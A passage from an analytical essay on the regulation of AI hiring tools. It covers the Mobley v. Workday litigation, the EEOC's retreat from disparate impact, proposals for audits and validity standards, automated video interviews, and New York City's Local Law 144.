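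*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether the vendor can be liable too. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform without receiving an offer. In July 2024 the court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but allowed the disparate-impact claims, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025). The court accepted that Workday could be acting as its customers' agent, which would make it an "employer" under the discrimination statutes, as the law firm Maynard Nexsen explained. The ruling concerned only Mobley's allegations, which he still has to prove.

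Mobley got this far without any employer's statistics, so the lack of data does not always stop a case at the start. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin let him notify other applicants over 40 so they could join the age claim, even though they had sought different jobs at different companies, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). In March 2026 she held that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the ADEA, as HR Dive (2026) reported. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held the opposite.

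The plaintiffs also allege that Workday's tools rely on proxies, such as medical leave and gaps in employment, which correlate with conditions such as cancer and asthma. Lin let this claim proceed in June 2026 and ruled that California's discrimination law could cover Workday's conduct even toward applicants in other states (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Workday replied that its technology assesses only job qualifications, not protected traits. As Kim had explained, software can discriminate even when it leaves out protected traits.

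The plaintiffs have since asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November 2026 and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday said there was no evidence its AI had scored or screened most of them. Applicants are unlikely to know whether an employer had switched on the relevant features.

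Workday also pointed out that the plaintiffs' expert had not analyzed age, because the data obtained from the company contained no ages. This supports Ajunwa's concern about records, since the missing ages have remained a problem even after a court allowed the case to proceed. Her proposed mandate might not have fixed this, because keeping applications does not require anyone to record applicants' ages.

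Workday says applicants described the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that used a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that did not. A full comparison of rejection rates showing the same pattern would count against blaming the software, but Workday's claim is based on statements by people in the lawsuit, who had mostly failed to get jobs wherever they applied. Lin will hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027.

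### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The EEOC supported Mobley earlier in the case. On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered the agency and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. By then the EEOC had deleted the guidance on hiring software it had cited in supporting him.

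In September 2025, news outlets reported that the EEOC would stop investigating charges that alleged only disparate impact, a change that Rep. Bobby Scott's office condemned. The agency's 2026 enforcement plan commits it to relying on the theory as little as possible, according to Seyfarth. Andrea Lucas, who now chairs the EEOC, told the 2023 hearing that existing laws gave robust protection against discrimination "provided that we use them to their full."

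The agency also plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, including the duty to keep records showing the impact of selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. DLA Piper's *US federal* noted that the Justice Department has concluded that the guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. By October 2026, a proposed rescission had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The Commission separately voted 2–1 to move toward ending employers' reports on workforce demographics. Seyfarth reported that Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal objected that investigations and analyses of disparate impact need such data.

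None of this repeals the disparate-impact provisions of Title VII, and applicants and state agencies can still enforce them. But the EEOC could demand an employer's hiring data before deciding whether to sue, while a private applicant generally has to file a lawsuit to get it.

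## Audits and federal guidance for hiring software

An audit can reveal a disparity before any applicant has to sue over it. Ajunwa called for mandatory audits of automated hiring systems in both 2020 and 2023, but the proposals differed on who should be in charge of them.

In her 2020 statement to the House, Ajunwa proposed two kinds of audit for hiring. Employers would regularly check their own hiring outcomes for disparate impact, a duty she compared to the financial self-audits required under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. An outside body would also examine the software, using teams of lawyers and software engineers or data scientists, and would return periodically to check for disparate impact, though she did not say how often.

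She left open whether the outside body should be public or private. A public body could be part of the EEOC and certify hiring platforms before employers could lawfully use them. Because government resources are scarce, she also suggested a private certifier modeled on LEED, the green-building label. Employers whose systems passed could display a "Fair Automated Hiring Mark" on their websites and job advertisements.

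LEED certification is voluntary, so the comparison fits a voluntary scheme better than a compulsory one. Employers with the most to hide would not apply for a voluntary hiring mark. If the law required certification, every lawful system would carry the mark, so it would not help applicants choose between employers.

Ajunwa's 2023 testimony does not mention the mark. She now told the EEOC that internal audits "are not enough" and asked it to require external ones, which the agency could conduct itself or certify private auditors to do. She also wanted it to build its own auditing software, perhaps with the Federal Trade Commission, and either offer audits to employers as a service or use the software in investigations.

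Doing both would create a conflict, because an employer that invited the EEOC to check its software might be giving evidence to an agency that could sue it. At the hearing, Ajunwa supported a safe harbor that would give companies that volunteered for outside audits a grace period to fix any problems. She did not say whether applicants could still sue over rejections that came before the fix. The EEOC could not have required audits under Title VII without new legislation.

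### Who would check the auditors?

Commissioner Keith Sonderling told Ajunwa that vendors had asked him why the EEOC couldn't stamp their products, as the Department of Agriculture does with organic food. According to the EEOC's transcript, she welcomed the idea but replied that the agency should certify auditors. A stamp would approve the software itself, even though the same software may produce a disparity at one employer and not at another because their applicants differ. Certification would show only that an auditor is competent, so someone would still have to pay for an audit of each system.

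Burrows asked whether auditors might go easy on the companies that paid them. Ajunwa accepted that this was a risk but expected the market to limit it, because other employers would stop hiring an auditor if an applicant exposed a problem the auditor had missed. That expectation is hard to reconcile with the rest of her testimony, because if applicants rarely find out why software rejected them, they will rarely expose a lenient auditor.

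Matthew Scherer, citing Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, suggested barring auditors from selling other services to their clients and publishing how often each auditor found discrimination. Alex Engler doubted that an effective auditing market would emerge without a regulator. He proposed that the EEOC acquire and evaluate hiring systems itself, much as the National Institute of Standards and Technology tests facial recognition software and publishes the results. His proposal resembles Ajunwa's for government audit tools, and it would avoid relying on auditors paid by vendors.

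In his opening statement, Sonderling had objected that no witness had ever designed, sold, bought or implemented workplace AI. He wanted a public comment period before the EEOC took any further action on AI. Commissioner Andrea Lucas shared his concern about the missing vendors, and raised it again after neither Ajunwa nor Heather Tinsley-Fix of AARP could tell her how common it still was for graduation-date menus to limit applicants by age. Vendors might have known, and they could also have explained what data an auditor could see. But their absence is not an argument against outside audits. Sonderling said the vendors he had met believed in their algorithms, and an audit would test whether that confidence was justified.

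### The Uniform Guidelines and validity

Ajunwa also asked the EEOC to issue a notice that the Uniform Guidelines govern the variables used in hiring algorithms. Lucas pointed out that federal agencies explained in 1979 that the Guidelines cover all selection procedures, including interviews and reviews of experience, and asked whether employers simply needed more education about them. Ajunwa agreed that a reminder was necessary, because employers could forget that AI is still a selection procedure.

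In her written proposal, Ajunwa asked for more than a reminder. The Guidelines recognize three kinds of validity, meaning evidence that a selection procedure measures or predicts something relevant to the job. The table shows how each applies to a video interview for a call-center job.

| Kind of validity | What the employer must show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Results predict, or correlate significantly with, important elements of job performance | Applicants with higher interview scores later resolve more customers' problems |
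| Content | The procedure is representative of important aspects of the job | Applicants respond to a recorded complaint like those they would handle at work |
| Construct | The procedure measures a characteristic that is important for success in the job | The score measures patience, and patience matters in handling complaints |

Under the Guidelines, an employer whose procedure has an adverse impact can generally justify it with any one of these three types of validity. Ajunwa wanted every variable in the software to meet all three, which would be much stricter. A typing test for typists can have good content validity without a study of how well its scores predict later performance. Her rule would require that study even if the test had no adverse impact.

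She had a good reason to want more than criterion validity, which can rest on a weak correlation. In a study of 1,000 workers, a correlation of 0.1 between scores and performance would be statistically significant. But it would account for only 1% of the variation in performance:

0.1² = 0.01.

The Guidelines already call for close review when a large study finds a low correlation and the procedure has a large adverse impact. Ajunwa told Lucas that variables should be "highly predictive," a higher standard than statistical significance.

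Even a strong correlation can mislead. If managers give unfairly high ratings to workers who resemble them, being named Jared could predict a good rating. The Guidelines tell employers to consider possible bias in such ratings. At the 2023 hearing, Manish Raghavan said that software may also predict performance well for men but poorly for women, especially if most of the training data came from men. He recommended reporting validity separately for each group, which requires knowing which group each person belongs to.

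In the 2020 hearing record published by the House Committee on Education and Labor, Lander said the Guidelines already worked for the new tools, while Yang said they needed updating. Lander was right that they cover algorithms, but Yang had the better argument about their adequacy, because they contain little about software that changes after an employer has validated it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian told the EEOC in 2023 that checks should continue for as long as such a system is in use. Scherer added that the Guidelines predate the ADA and so leave out many rights that disabled applicants now have.

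### Automated video interviews

In a typical automated video interview, an applicant records answers to preset questions and software scores them. Ajunwa told the House in 2020 that these systems could assess word choice, speech patterns and facial expressions. One vendor, HireVue, had delivered more than 5 million video interviews and reportedly captured over a million data elements per minute of video. She warned that developers had trained many of these systems on white men's faces and voices, so the software might misread other people.

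By 2023, Ajunwa wanted automated video interviews banned. She compared them to phrenology, the discredited practice of judging character from the shape of the skull. She argued that software marketed as detecting emotions can discriminate because people of different cultures and genders express emotions differently. She also warned that speech scoring could penalize applicants for their accents, citing an audit that suggested this might already be happening at HireVue.

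Ajunwa's objection is strongest against facial analysis. It has no obvious content validity for a call-center job, since customers never see the agent's face. To show construct validity, a vendor would have to prove that facial movements reveal a characteristic the job requires. HireVue, the best-known vendor, announced in January 2021 that it had stopped using facial analysis, after its own research found that the technique added little predictive value. That finding supports Ajunwa's skepticism, but HireVue had dropped the practice two years before she asked for the ban.

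The comparison with phrenology is less convincing when software scores only the content of an applicant's answers. Someone who explains how to calm an angry customer shows a skill the job requires. The scoring may still be inaccurate or biased, but a validity study can test that. A ban on inferring emotions from faces or voices would address Ajunwa's main objection and still allow interviews scored only on content. The European Union has prohibited AI that makes such inferences in the workplace since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons.

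Ajunwa overstated how common automated interviews had become. She told the EEOC that their use had risen to 86% of organizations in 2020, from 60% that used video interviews in 2018. The 86% comes from a Gartner survey published in April 2020 and is the share of organizations conducting virtual interviews during the pandemic, including video calls between a recruiter and an applicant. The 60% also covers video interviews in general, so neither number shows how many employers used software to score applicants.

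### What Congress and the EEOC did

In December 2020, ten months after Ajunwa testified to the House, its Committee on Education and Labor published a report on the future of work. The committee recommended periodic independent audits of predictive hiring tools, rules on keeping applicants' data, and a new EEOC division for digital discrimination. It also said the Uniform Guidelines were overdue for an update. Several of these recommendations match Ajunwa's, but the committee's staff had met hundreds of stakeholders, so the overlap does not show that the ideas came from her. Congress did not enact the audit requirement or create the division.

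The EEOC launched its Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Fairness Initiative in 2021, according to Sidley's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission Looks at AI* (2023). It held listening sessions, trained its staff and began publishing guidance. In May 2022 it explained how hiring software could violate the ADA. One example was video interview software that judges problem-solving ability from speech patterns, which would probably score someone with a speech impediment unfairly.

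In May 2023, less than four months after Ajunwa's testimony, the EEOC published guidance on hiring software and Title VII. The agency confirmed that the Uniform Guidelines apply to algorithms used in hiring decisions, and that an employer can be liable for a tool designed by a vendor. The guidance was close to the notice Ajunwa had requested, but it omitted her stricter test of validity and her rule on unfinished applications. The EEOC encouraged employers to audit themselves but did not require outside audits. It issued the document as technical assistance, without the public comment period Sonderling had wanted.

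The EEOC removed the 2022 and 2023 documents from its website in January 2025, after the change of administration. In February 2026 Lucas, who by then chaired the agency, asked the Justice Department whether its interpretation of disparate impact was constitutional. The department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) answered on 9 June that neither the interpretation nor the Uniform Guidelines were constitutional. The federal personnel office, OPM, then deleted references to the Guidelines from its regulations, saying they encouraged race-conscious decisions.

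The EEOC divided its plan to rescind the Guidelines into two parts, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). It scheduled a final rule for November 2026 that would withdraw the advice on validity and take effect in January 2027. The proposal to rescind the record-keeping requirements must first go through public comment. The latest step Law360 reported was a White House review of the proposed rescission.

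Without the Guidelines, employers would still have to justify a practice that causes a disparate impact, but they would lose the standard method for doing so. Courts might still find that method persuasive. Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal had objected to the agency's broader retreat from disparate impact partly because AI hiring tools can contain "inherent biases," as quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*.

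Bills in Congress have gone further than the EEOC has. The No Robot Bosses Act, introduced in 2023, would have required annual independent testing of automated employment systems for bias, but it lapsed in January 2025. The AI Civil Rights Act, which Senator Ed Markey reintroduced in December 2025, would require independent audits of AI used in hiring and other important decisions if a preliminary review found harm plausible. Congress has not passed it.

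### New York City's experience with compulsory audits

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using some hiring software unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor compares selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the software.

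Local Law 144 does not set a minimum ratio that a tool must meet. If a tool advances 40% of men and 28% of women, the employer must publish the ratio of 0.70, but the law allows it to keep using the tool. The audit does not have to cover age, disability or validity. The city's rules apply only to tools whose output is the sole factor, outweighs every other factor or overrides a human decision, so they exclude software that merely informs a recruiter's judgment.

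Few employers appear to have published audits. For *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, since some may not have used covered software and employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. However, an employer with a bad audit result has an incentive to decide that it doesn't. Lara Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and found that the law also did not clearly define who counts as an independent auditor.

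The city's enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about the tools to the city's 311 hotline went to the wrong place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, but the auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

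Relying on complaints has the same problem as relying on lawsuits, because applicants seldom know what software an employer used. Ajunwa's 2020 option of certifying systems before use would handle this better than her 2023 proposal, because the regulator would have a list of approved systems and could look for employers using others. Certification would cost more to run and would need a clear definition of a hiring system so that employers could not exempt themselves.

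Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have required employers to assess high-risk AI for discrimination. In May 2026, before the law took effect, the state replaced it with a narrower one based mainly on notices, explanations and human review, due to start in January 2027. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect or using zip codes as a proxy for protected traits. Illinois also requires employers to tell workers and applicants when they use AI in employment decisions, but does not require audits.
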